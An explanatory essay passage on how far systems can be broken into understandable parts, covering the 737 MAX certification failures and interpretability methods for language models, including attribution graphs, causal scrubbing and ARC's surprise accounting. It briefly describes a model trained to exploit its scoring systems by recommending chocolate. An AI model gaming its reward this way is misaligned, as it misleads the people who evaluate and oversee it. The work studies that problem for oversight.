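The 6% figure assumes that mistakes are independent, which may not be true in practice. If one misunderstanding tends to make many stories wrong together, mistakes cluster and a larger share of programs have none. In the extreme case where the stories are either all true or all false, they would all be true 99.9% of the time and all be false the other 0.1%, which would be disastrous.

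Simon tells a parable with similar arithmetic. Two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, make watches of 1,000 parts, and each time they add a part, a phone call has a 1% chance of interrupting them. Tempus's unfinished watches fall apart whenever he puts them down, so he completes only about 44 of every million he starts. Hora builds units of ten parts that hold together, then combines these into larger units, and those into a watch. He completes about nine out of ten units without interruption and loses only a few parts when interrupted. Simon estimates that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long per watch.

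Simon wanted to explain why evolution produces systems with subsystems. His argument gives a reason besides Wentworth's to expect that a search might find separable parts, though it applies only where the intermediate stages are stable.

The parable also suggests that a reviewer can limit mistakes by checking each story before others rely on it. A checked story is a little like one of Hora's finished units. If a second check caught nine in ten of the mistakes in the 2,801 stories, the chance that every story is correct would rise from 6% to about 76%.

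### Accidents without a broken part

Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety depends on how a system's components interact, so accidents can occur even when every component works as specified.

One of her examples is a chemical reactor under computer control. The programmers had instructions that if anything went wrong in the plant, the computer should sound an alarm and leave the controls as they were. A warning about low oil in a gearbox arrived when the computer had just added a catalyst and started to increase the flow of cooling water. The computer sounded the alarm and kept the flow where it was. The reactor overheated and released its contents into the air.

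Leaving the controls alone is safe if the plant is in a steady state. In a contract, that condition would be an assumption, and nobody had written it down. A defender of contracts could say that the engineers should have added it, but the need for it is easier to see afterwards. Leveson wants engineers to start with the accidents they have to prevent and work out what each part must and must not do. This gives them a better chance of finding such an assumption in time, but somebody still has to imagine the accident.

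### The Boeing 737 MAX

In 2017 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified a new version of the Boeing 737, the MAX. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), Boeing had changed the size and position of the engines and added an automatic function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to keep the aircraft handling like earlier 737s. MCAS could push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air, was too high.

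One MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, about twelve minutes after takeoff, and another crashed in Ethiopia the following March, after about six. The crashes killed 346 people. DW's *Boeing and FAA at fault over 737 MAX certification* reports that investigators suspected MCAS had pushed the noses down because of readings from a single faulty sensor. If so, both accidents involved a broken part, but the sensor fault was so dangerous because of what MCAS did with the readings.

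The FAA asked an international team, the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), to examine the certification of the flight controls. In *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), JATR found that the documents Boeing submitted did not evaluate MCAS "as a complete and integrated function". Boeing had spread its safety analyses over several documents and reused parts of the analysis for the previous model without evaluating them sufficiently. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard analysis, too late to influence the design. Boeing kept the details, including important assumptions, in internal documents.

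The rules relied on something like the inference from parts to whole. When a manufacturer modifies an existing aircraft, it must reassess the parts it changed and those affected by the changes, but not the rest. JATR found that Boeing and the FAA had followed this procedure, and that it worked for separate changes but did not adequately address their cumulative effects or how the changed systems worked together.

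Some of the certification documents were also out of date. Boeing originally designed MCAS for high-speed turns, then modified it to act at low speeds as well, but did not update all the documents to match. JATR's chair, Christopher Hart, said the change turned a relatively benign system into a much more aggressive one, and asked whether poor communication had kept people from considering the consequences.

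The most serious gap was the assumption in Boeing's safety analysis that pilots would act immediately to relieve strong forces on the controls. In effect, MCAS's contract was that a false activation would be manageable if pilots responded this way. Boeing had reused assumptions from earlier models about how pilots would respond to a faulty angle-of-attack reading, without formally validating them. JATR found that adding MCAS made these assumptions invalid under certain conditions.

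A false reading could set off cockpit warnings while MCAS moved the nose down. Boeing's analysis of a false MCAS activation did not adequately consider that the warnings might distract the pilots from noticing the movement. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) that FAA guidance let manufacturers make assumptions about pilots' responses without clear direction on how to account for several alerts at once. The NTSB's chairman said that the crews had not reacted as Boeing and the FAA had assumed they would (quoted in AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB*, 2019).

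Pilots are a bit like the consumers in Simon's economy, who link industries that otherwise have little to do with one another. Two aircraft systems that are not wired together still interact if the same two people have to respond to both. The pilots had little chance of understanding this interaction because their operating manual did not explain MCAS, although a draft had included information about it. The omission also meant that the FAA board that assesses training needs was not fully aware of the function.

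The main technical faults were not hard to understand. The FAA's summary of its own review (2022) lists three safety issues with MCAS itself: it relied on a single sensor, it could repeat its command after resetting, and it had too much power to move the nose down. JATR believed the FAA would probably have brought about safer design changes if it had been involved in certifying MCAS. JATR also recommended that the FAA assess every future change from the perspective of the whole aircraft, including the flight and maintenance crews.

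## How far trained neural networks can be taken apart

Investigators of the 737 MAX could ask about a sensor, a flight-control function and a cockpit warning because Boeing had designed the aircraft in parts. Nobody divides a trained network this way. Developers choose its neurons, attention heads and layers, but these units are a little like the transistors in Jonas and Kording's microprocessor, too small to explain much on their own. If a network has parts with helpful stories, as Flint's definition requires, researchers have to find them after training.

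### Features

Most neurons in language models respond to a mixture of unrelated things, so researchers can't simply label one neuron "dogs" and another "capital cities" and follow the connections. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) attribute this partly to *superposition*, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them.

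Suppose a network has only two numbers to record whether a text is about sport, law or music. It could use (1, 0) for sport, (−0.5, 0.87) for law and (−0.5, −0.87) for music. To check for a topic, a later layer multiplies the two numbers by that topic's own pair and adds the results. For a text about law, the check for law gives 1 and the other two give −0.5, so a unit that ignores negative results picks out law. If a text is about both sport and law, the two pairs add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the checks for sport and law each give only 0.5, so this method works best when topics rarely occur together. Neither number has a meaning of its own, since the first is positive for sport and negative for both law and music.

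A *feature* is a direction of this kind, a pattern across many numbers that stands for something. To find features in a real model, Ameisen and colleagues train a second network, which they call a cross-layer transcoder. In a transformer, layers of ordinary neurons alternate with attention layers. The transcoder receives the same numbers as the neurons and learns to produce the same output, but it has to do so with features that are nearly all at zero for any one token (a word or piece of a word). Its training minimises

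Σ (ŷ − y)² + λ × (a penalty for active features),

where y is what the neurons put out, ŷ is the transcoder's imitation, and the sum runs over the layers. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse imitation.

The largest transcoders had 10 million features for an 18-layer test model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. On average, only 88 features were active at any one token in the test model, and 235 in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it and the words it makes more likely.

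### Replacement models and attribution graphs

Researchers can replace the neurons with the features they have found to make a *replacement model*, which keeps the original's attention layers. Ameisen and colleagues compared the 18-layer model with its replacement on varied prompts and found that the two had the same most likely next token for 50% of them. The test was fairly hard, because it used only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Small errors also build up, since each layer works on the output of the layers before it.

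A replacement model that disagrees with the original half the time is a poor guide to any particular answer. The researchers therefore build a *local* replacement model for each prompt they study. At each layer, they add a correction for the features' errors, and they hold the attention patterns at their original values. The corrections guarantee that the local model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, so this agreement is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

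An *attribution graph* is a diagram of how the local replacement produces one output token. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the possible outputs and "error nodes", which stand for the corrections. The strength of an arrow from a feature is the feature's activity multiplied by the weight of the connection. If a "Texas" feature has an activity of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin", the arrow between them has a strength of 2. If a "capital" feature contributes another 1.5 and an error node 0.5, the "Austin" feature receives 4 in total, and the researchers can explain 3.5 of it.

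The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of arrows. An algorithm removes the nodes and arrows with the least influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes, and the smaller graph explains about 20% less of the behaviour. The researchers then manually group features with similar roles.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". Because the graph describes the replacement model, the researchers tested this explanation on the original. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland, the model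 answered "Sacramento".

This chain from Dallas through Texas to Austin is a *circuit*, a set of connected components that carries out one identifiable piece of a network's computation. It has the form Flint wants, with a few parts, a short explanation of each, and a simple account of how they fit together.

### How much the graphs explain

Lindsey and colleagues say they gained insight they judged satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that even these successes capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. When the method works, the overall picture is usually clear within one or two hours. At that rate, explaining 250 answers would take 250 to 500 hours, not counting failed attempts, and each graph covers the choice of only one token.

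Some of the loss comes from the features. Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoders reproduced the neurons' output with an average normalised error of about 11.5% in the 18-layer model and 21.7% in Haiku. Pruning the graph to simplify the explanation makes it less accurate still. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, which roughly means that features rather than errors supplied 87% of the input to its important nodes. The score fell to 0.70 with 55 nodes and 0.58 with 27.

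The graphs also don't show how the model's attention patterns form, because the method takes those patterns as given. When Haiku had to choose the year in which the Second World War ended, it correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph traced this answer to a feature active on the correct option, but did not show how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because that step depends on attention patterns.

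In another case, someone asked the model for a program that searches a computer for passwords, and disguised the request with scrambled spelling and capital letters. The model refused, but the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from because nearly all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes. This failure matters because unusual inputs are often the ones a reviewer most wants explained.

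The names that people give to features can also be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues were able to check their names for addition features, because there are only 10,000 ways to add two numbers from 0 to 99 and they could see how each feature behaved on all of them. They had made many mistakes when they relied on examples of text. For instance, they thought one feature represented any sum ending in 5, when it actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They expect such mistakes to be worse for vaguer subjects, such as the many kinds of refusal, where nobody can check every case.

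Other features were narrower than their names suggest. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during", but found no feature that was active for all of them. Larger transcoders made this problem worse, although they reproduced the original model more accurately.

Finally, long chains in a graph are less reliable than short ones. When the researchers made the same change to the original model and to its local replacement, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated), but the differences grew considerably from layer to layer.

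### Words the model could say

A 2026 method looks for something more limited than a full account of an answer. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, search a model's activity for concepts that the model is ready to put into words. They estimate how a tiny change at one layer would affect the final layer, at the same token and at later ones, and average the result over 1,000 texts. In symbols, they calculate

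J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_layer,

where h stands for the activity at a given point. From this they get a direction for every token in the model's vocabulary, which tends to make the model say that token sooner or later. They call the method the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for J, and they call the patterns that people can build from a few of these directions the J-space.

One of their prompts is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The direction for "spider" becomes active in the middle layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced this direction with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. They made similar replacements on 50 questions that each required an unstated intermediate step. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the answer that fitted the new concept in 54% of trials, and Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5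 each did so in 70%.

These are good results for such a simple method. It produces a short list of words that anyone can read, and the researchers can test the list by changing it. But about 25 of the directions are typically active at once, and they account for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activity.

Most ordinary processing also seems to bypass the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced the "Spanish" direction with the "French" one. When they asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. When they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. In another experiment, they removed the most active J-space directions across a wide band of layers. The model could still judge sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but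 its accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero.

A list of words also doesn't show how the words combine. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active. The system may be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Researchers would also have to find out whether this was a goal, a belief or a supposition. These differences matter more than the words to an overseer deciding whether to intervene.

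Gurnee and colleagues say they have no evidence that the rest of the processing consists of separate modules, but they found that directions in the J-space connect to more of the model's components than other directions do. Like the consumers in Simon's economy, these links make the whole harder to divide. If every part communicates through a shared channel, a reader can watch that channel instead of examining the parts. But the Spanish passage shows that parts of the model can use the same information without going through the J-space.

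### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

A *faithful explanation* describes the process that produces a network's behaviour. An explanation can predict the network's output and still describe the wrong process. Researchers test for faithfulness in two main ways, both of which change the network's internal activity.

*Causal abstraction*, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues applied to neural networks in 2021, compares a network with a simpler algorithm. The researcher first proposes where in the network each of the algorithm's intermediate results is represented. The researcher then runs the network on two inputs, copies the activity at one of those places from the second run into the first, and checks whether the network's output matches the algorithm's output after the same swap. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if the outputs match for every pair of inputs and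 every intermediate result. In practice, researchers report the percentage of trials in which they match.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and a researcher thinks that it first adds a and b, stores the result in a part P, and then adds c. She runs it on (2, 3, 4), which gives 9, and on (5, 1, 7), which gives 13. Then she repeats the first run, but replaces P's activity with its activity from the second run. If she is right, P carries 5 + 1 = 6, and the network should answer 6 + 4 = 10. An answer of 13 would suggest that P holds the sum of all three numbers. If the answer is 9, the network isn't relying on P, or not on P alone.

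In 2022, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research introduced *causal scrubbing*, which tests whether an explanation has left anything out. The researcher replaces as much of the network's activity as her explanation allows, then checks whether the network still does the task. In the same example, she claims that P depends only on a + b, that another part, Q, depends only on c, and that the rest of the network doesn't matter. When the network runs on (2, 3, 4), she can therefore replace P's activity with its activity from a run on (1, 4, 8), because 1 + 4 = 2 + 3. She can take Q's activity from a run on (6, 0, 4), because c is 4 in both, and everything else from runs on random inputs. The network should still answer 9. If P also contains information about a alone, and the network uses it, the answer may change.

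Researchers do this for many inputs and calculate how much of the network's performance survives:

(L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_original).

L_original is the network's normal loss, L_scrubbed is its loss after the replacements, and L_random is its loss when the answers have nothing to do with the questions. If these are 0.1, 0.4 and 2.1, the score is 1.7 / 2.0, or 85%. This does not mean the researcher has explained 85% of the mechanism, because two effects she overlooked may cancel out.

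Both scores also depend on which inputs the researcher tries. A single-stage sorting network had trouble with closely spaced numbers but still got a nearly perfect score on random lists. An explanation of the network that omits this weakness could also score nearly perfectly on those lists.

### When several explanations pass

An explanation that passes one of these tests may not be the only one that would. Suppose a network has two pathways that can each produce the right answer alone. A researcher who deletes everything except the first pathway finds that the network still works and concludes that this pathway is the circuit for the task. A colleague who keeps only the second pathway concludes that the second is the circuit. A third researcher switches off one pathway at a time, sees no change either time, and might decide that neither matters.

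Real models often have overlapping pathways. Lindsey and colleagues found them for almost every prompt they investigated. In the Dallas example, a direct connection from Dallas to Austin runs alongside the route through Texas. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, one pathway estimates the size of the answer while another works out the last digit. Suppressing the features for "ends in 6" left the first pathway mostly intact, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. Adding 9 to itself would give the last digit 8. But suppressing the features for "ends in 9" gave 91, not the 92 that the same reasoning predicts, so this explanation is not quite right.

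A pathway that looks weak in a graph can still determine the model's answer. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that had learned to recommend chocolate in recipes, one of many habits that supposedly led scoring systems to rate its answers higher. They found features that represented these habits in general. When asked for the best thing to put in soup, the model answered "Chocolate", and most of the support for this answer came from pathways that did not involve the general features. Suppressing those features still changed the answer to "vegetables", an effect that someone who kept only the strongest pathways would have missed.

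Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue that language models generally produce outputs through coalitions of mechanisms that differ in reliability, and that several coalitions may be able to do the same task without any of them being indispensable. They don't think this is necessarily a defect, because overlapping mechanisms can make a model more robust. But the overlap makes the model harder to review. If a sound procedure and a crude shortcut agree on every test question, a reviewer who finds the sound one still won't know which will determine the output when they disagree.

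Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) studied the problem systematically in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained networks on simple logical functions such as "A or B, but not both", and kept the networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. A person can compute this function by checking that at least one of A and B is true and that they are not both true, or by checking whether A is true without B and then whether B is true without A. These procedures always give the same answer but involve different intermediate steps. Examining a network still did not establish which procedure it used. The researchers found that several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. More than one algorithm could also pass the causal test for the same network, and one algorithm could match it in several different places.

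Small logical functions may make this problem look worse than it is, because there are so few cases in which an explanation could fail. A larger task would rule out more candidate explanations. But researchers can't list all the candidates for a larger network, so they usually stop when they find one that passes their tests.

A more general difficulty is that the researcher has to specify how the algorithm maps onto the network, such as which activity in P corresponds to a sum of 6 in the addition example. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if this mapping can be arbitrarily complicated, any network can match any algorithm under fairly mild assumptions. They also demonstrate this with language models whose weights were still random. These models could not complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink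 to" with the right name, yet with a flexible enough mapping, an algorithm for the task matched them in 100% of trials.

The match was possible because the mapping itself supplied the structure that the test was meant to find in the network. Similarly, someone can claim that a random string of letters is a coded novel if they are allowed a codebook as long as the novel. Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear mappings, which treat each concept as a direction in the network's activity. But the test then assumes that networks store concepts as directions, so a correct explanation could fail if the network stored some concepts differently.

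In Flint's terms, the mapping between the algorithm and the network is part of the story. A three-line algorithm with a million-parameter mapping is not a simple account of a network, so researchers who report the algorithm should also report the size of the mapping.

### Networks trained to come apart

Ordinary training doesn't reward separable parts, so developers can try adding a reward for them. *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known attempt, in which OpenAI trained small models with most of their weights forced to zero, including the one that closes quoted strings. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections and researchers can find usable parts without training a second network.

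In the quotation-mark circuit, the model first records single and double quotation marks separately. Two neurons then turn this into two signals, one for whether a quotation mark is present and one for its type. When the string has to end, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal from it. The model then outputs a closing mark of the same type. Each part can be described briefly, and a person can check all the connections in a few minutes.

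On a set of simple tasks, the circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss. But Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary one of the same ability. Larger sparse models offered a better combination of ability and clarity, but the researchers had not managed to keep the circuits understandable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, while commercial language models have billions.

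Developers may be able to reduce this drawback by changing a model after its ordinary training. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, removed all but a fraction of a percent of the attention connections in models of up to about a billion parameters, without making them worse at predicting text. Circuits for particular tasks then had up to 100 times fewer connections. The method simplifies how a model moves information between tokens, but it leaves the neurons as tangled as before. Gao and colleagues have also tried linking a sparse model to an ordinary one so that people can use the sparse model to understand the ordinary one. That work is preliminary, and researchers would again have to show that the two models use the same mechanisms.

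### Measured against Flint's definition

Flint's definition requires parts with helpful stories, and researchers can now find some in trained networks. The Texas features and the quotation-mark circuit both have simple stories that correctly predicted the effects of changing the network. Flint had little evidence of this kind in 2020. But the stories apply only to particular prompts and tasks, and the work on addition shows that a reasonable label can easily be false.

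The parts should themselves consist of comprehensible parts, but there are far fewer results on this requirement. Ameisen and colleagues call their transcoders a "flat" instrument because every feature is on the same level. The level below the features is plain arithmetic, and the level above consists of groups that the researchers assemble by hand for each prompt. Nobody has divided a trained network into anything like the five levels of the program in the earlier worked example.

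Trained networks fall furthest short of the definition in their amount of glue. After pruning, an attribution graph for one token often still has tens of thousands of arrows, hundreds of times the 50 lines that the worked example allowed for each part. Ameisen and colleagues also tried to map the connections between features for all prompts at once. Many of the strongest connections made no sense because they joined features that are never active together, so these connections have no effect in practice. The map became readable mainly when they kept to a narrow subject such as addition.

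Better tools may reduce the glue, since some of it comes from transcoders that split one concept into dozens of features, but Lindsey and colleagues suspect that much of it comes from the model itself. They report "massive complexity" behind even simple responses and write that a faithful description of the mechanisms apparently requires an overwhelmingly large graph. If they are right, an ordinary language model will exceed Flint's limit however it is divided into parts, and developers who want a comprehensible model will have to train it differently.

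## What a complete explanation of a network would be

An attribution graph explains part of one answer from a very large model. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has instead asked what it would take to explain a very small model completely. In January 2026 it released a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, described in *AlgZoo*. The largest network its researchers believed they more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. They had put a lot of work into one with 432 parameters but failed to understand it.

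They could make this distinction because they had a definition of full understanding, probably the most exact anyone has proposed for trained networks.

### Deducing how accurate a network is

Developers usually measure accuracy by *sampling*, which means running a network on random inputs and assuming that the results are representative. A *mechanistic estimate* is a figure for a network's accuracy or loss that someone deduces from its structure. In ARC's view, an explanation of a trained network amounts to a mechanistic estimate of its loss. (The AlgZoo examples use accuracy, which is closely related and easier to interpret.)

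ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) says that "mechanistic" has no formal definition, but illustrates it with an example. Suppose a network takes strings of 20 ones and zeros, and a rough argument from its structure suggests that its average output is 0. Someone runs it on 100 strings and gets 1 every time. Sampling gives an estimate of 1, but a mechanistic estimate would be 100 / 2²⁰, or about 0.0001, because nothing they know about the structure connects those 100 strings with the million or so others. If the network does always output 1, ARC expects that there is a short explanation, but it can't inform the mechanistic estimate until someone finds it.

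A mechanistic estimate can be very crude. If a network has to choose one of ten positions, someone could put its accuracy at 10% without looking at a single weight. ARC therefore judges estimates in two ways, the simpler of which is to compare their errors with those of sampling for the same amount of computation. After N random runs, the expected squared error of a sampled accuracy is

p(1 − p) / N,

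where p is the true accuracy. For a network that is right 95.3% of the time, 1,000 runs give an expected squared error of about 0.000045, or a typical error of 0.7 percentage points. A mechanistic estimate that costs as much as those 1,000 runs has to come at least as close on average.

ARC conjectures that this is possible for every network, given a suitable explanation whose length is at most roughly proportional to the number of parameters. It calls this conjecture the matching sampling principle. To rule out explanations that just state the accuracy, ARC requires the same explanation to support good answers to randomly chosen questions about the network.

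Knowing a network's structure can save an enormous amount of computation. Suppose a network causes a catastrophe only when three conditions hold together, and each has a one-in-a-million chance. An analyst who knows from the structure that the conditions are independent can estimate each chance with about a million runs and multiply the three estimates to get 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling the catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸ runs.

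### Counting coincidences

The other way to judge an estimate is *surprise accounting*, which measures how much of a network's behaviour still looks like luck once someone has explained it. ARC measures surprise in bits. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so correctly guessing a coin toss carries one. The formula is

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

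The first term counts the facts about the network that had to turn out a certain way for the explanation to work. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour remains given those facts.

ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) works through the example of a circuit with eight true-or-false inputs. The circuit combines them using AND, OR and NOT gates and outputs "true" for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

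| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Every AND in one half is also an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate outputs "true" for three quarters of random inputs, so once someone notices that the last gate is an OR, each of the 256 results carries only log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits. Someone who sees all the patterns will also see that the bottom half of the circuit computes the opposite of the top half, so the last gate always outputs "true".

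ARC says someone has fully understood a trained network when the total surprise is no greater than the bits of optimization used to select it. Trying 1,024 random networks and keeping the best uses 10 bits of optimization, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Training is a far more powerful selection process, but it can still account for only a limited amount of coincidence. If an explanation contains more than that, there is probably a better one.

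The number of bits depends on what else the network could have been. Noticing the OR gate counts as one bit because ARC assumes the gate would otherwise have been an AND. If the designer had chosen at random from four kinds of gate, the same observation would count as two bits.

### The ten-parameter network

The AlgZoo networks that ARC has studied longest find the position of the second-largest number in a list. They are recurrent networks, which read one number at a time and carry their neurons' activity to the next step. In the smallest example, the list has two numbers, so the network has to find the position of the smaller one. This network has two neurons, A and B, and ten weights. The inputs come from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve centred on 0.

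Call the first number x and the second y, and suppose that x is positive. If one rescales the neurons in a way that leaves the output unchanged, their final activity is

A = max(0, y − ax) and B = max(0, cx − y),

where a is between 0 and 1 and c is at least 1. The network then calculates

D = QB − PA,

where P and Q are positive. It answers "second" if D is positive and "first" if D is negative.

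ARC also built a perfect version by hand, in which a and c are both 1 and P equals Q. Given 3 and then 5, this version gets A = 2 and B = 0, so D is negative and it correctly answers "first". For the trained network, there are three cases to check:

- If y is less than ax, only B is active. The network answers "second", which is right because y is less than x.
- If y is greater than cx, only A is active. The network answers "first", which is right because y is greater than x.
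- If y lies between ax and cx, both neurons are active, and D = (Pa + Qc)x − (P + Q)y.

In the last case, the network is right for every pair only if Pa + Qc exactly equals P + Q. Training made the two sums equal to within about one part in 2,048 (2¹¹). The network therefore makes mistakes only when x and y are nearly equal, such as 1.0000 and 1.0003. On a graph of x against y, these mistakes fill a thin sliver beside the line y = x. When x is negative, there are three similar cases and another sliver.

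A pair of standard normal numbers is equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre of the graph, so the error rate is the share of a full turn that the slivers take up. Each of the two slivers has an angle of about 1/4,096 of a radian, so together they take up about 1/2,048 of a radian out of 2π. That is about 1 in 13,000, very close to the rate that ARC measured. Someone relying on sampling would expect to see only one mistake in 13,000 runs, and would need many more runs to estimate the rate well.

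ARC counts 40 bits of surprise in this explanation. Checking the signs of all ten weights, and whether each of the four weights that carry activity forward is larger or smaller than 1, adds 14 bits. Checking which of x and y has the larger multiplier in the four cases with one active neuron adds 4. The near-equality in each of the two remaining cases adds 11 bits, for 22 together. Almost nothing is left over because the calculation is nearly exact.

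The 4 bits look unnecessary. When only B is active, for example, D = Qcx − Qy, and the earlier check that c is at least 1 settles which multiplier is larger. Lowering the total to 36 bits would make the explanation slightly better, but the change shows that the score depends on how carefully someone counts the bits.

The amount of optimization that went into the network is harder to determine than the 40 bits it is compared with. ARC judges that 40 bits "plausibly" matches this amount, since training probably had to make the two sums nearly equal, but it did not measure the optimization. The size of the weights sets an upper limit, which would be 320 bits at 32 bits per weight. The true figure could be well below that, and possibly below 40.

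Still, a person who has this explanation would understand the network by almost any definition. They can follow it in a few minutes, use it to name inputs that the network will get wrong, and repair the network by changing its weights.

### Networks with 32 and 432 parameters

The 32-parameter network has four neurons, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC's researchers again divided the inputs into cases, but there were too many to check each one separately with a reasonable amount of computation, so they found approximate symmetries that let them treat similar cases together. Their estimate was roughly as efficient as sampling. They think they have more or less fully understood the network, though they are less sure than with the smaller one. They also used what they had learned to build a version by hand that is right 99.99% of the time.

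The 432-parameter network has 16 neurons, takes ten numbers as input and answers correctly 95.3% of the time. Checking it case by case is infeasible because the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of steps. The researchers instead looked for neurons with recognisable functions, and found a group of five with few strong connections to the rest.

Two of these neurons together track the largest number so far. The other three each calculate how much larger it is than the latest number, but one leaves out the previous number and another leaves out the one before that. After the network has read 3, 5 and 1, the neuron that leaves nothing out holds about 5 − 1 = 4. The neuron that leaves out the 5 holds about 3 − 1 = 2. Because these values differ, 5 must have been the largest number, and the next largest must be 2 + 1 = 3.

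ARC extended this idea into a handmade network that calculates the maximum with each of the ten numbers left out in turn. It gets 99% right, but it needs 22 neurons and the trained network has only 16, so the trained network can't be a copy of it. The researchers could not match most of the trained network's neurons to those in the handmade version. Their descriptions of the first five neurons are only approximate, and the errors become more serious as the neurons get more complicated. Most of the other 11 have many more connections than the first five.

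This would be a good result by the usual standards of circuits research, since the five neurons have short explanations that fit together. It fails ARC's test because the researchers could not derive an adequate estimate of the network's accuracy from those explanations. They would consider matching sampling on this network a major breakthrough, and they challenged other researchers to do it. Full understanding, as measured by surprise accounting, would be even harder to achieve.

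ARC's test is useful because a researcher can't pass it by leaving out the difficult parts. Someone could describe five of the 16 neurons correctly and not know whether the other 11 help the network or cause most of its mistakes, but estimating the network's accuracy requires accounting for all 16.

### Shorter proofs

Approximation errors are an even bigger problem for anyone who wants a proof. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer to find the largest number in a list in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, then constructed several proofs of a lower bound on its accuracy.

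The longest proof checks every possible list. For lists of four numbers between 0 and 63, for example, there are 64⁴, or almost 17 million. This gives the exact accuracy without any insight into the network. At the other extreme, it takes no work to prove that the accuracy is at least 0%. The proofs in between use knowledge of the mechanism to cover many lists at once. One approach groups lists by their largest number, their last number, how many other numbers they contain and how far those fall below the largest.

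ARC, which supported this work, concludes from it that a shorter proof of an equally good bound reflects more understanding. In terms of surprise accounting, proof length corresponds to the surprise of the explanation, and the looseness of the bound to the surprise that remains.

But a proof has to allow for the worst possible combination of everything it leaves out. Suppose it leaves out 20 small interactions, each of which might raise or lower a score by 0.1. It then has to allow for a drop of 2. If the interactions are independent and each is as likely to raise the score as to lower it, their total effect is typically only about 0.45. In the experiments, the shorter proofs gave much looser bounds, and ARC thinks guarantees of this kind will be unworkable for large networks.

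ARC's alternative is to assume there is no hidden pattern until somebody points one out. For example, mathematicians have not proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but a tenth is a sensible estimate for anyone who knows of no pattern. When ARC's researchers applied this approach to the transformer from the compact-proofs experiment, their estimates were much closer to its true accuracy than the bounds were.

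A heuristic estimate can be wrong in either direction, whereas a loose proof may understate how well a network works but will never overstate it. Someone who misses an important pattern when making the estimate may conclude that a dangerous network is safe.

### Progress on the challenge

Several people responded to the AlgZoo post by investigating the 432-parameter network. Keane found that it became 100% accurate when he set all but the two largest numbers in each list to zero, and that disabling almost any neuron badly reduced its accuracy. Another participant asked for an estimate of the accuracy, which would mean deducing the relevant patterns from the weights instead of observing them by running the network. Keane replied by showing that if one knows which neurons are active at each step, the whole calculation reduces to ordinary linear algebra. This is an advance in describing the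 network, but he wasn't sure he had done exactly what was asked, and the results he summarised concern how the calculation works rather than how often it gives the right answer.

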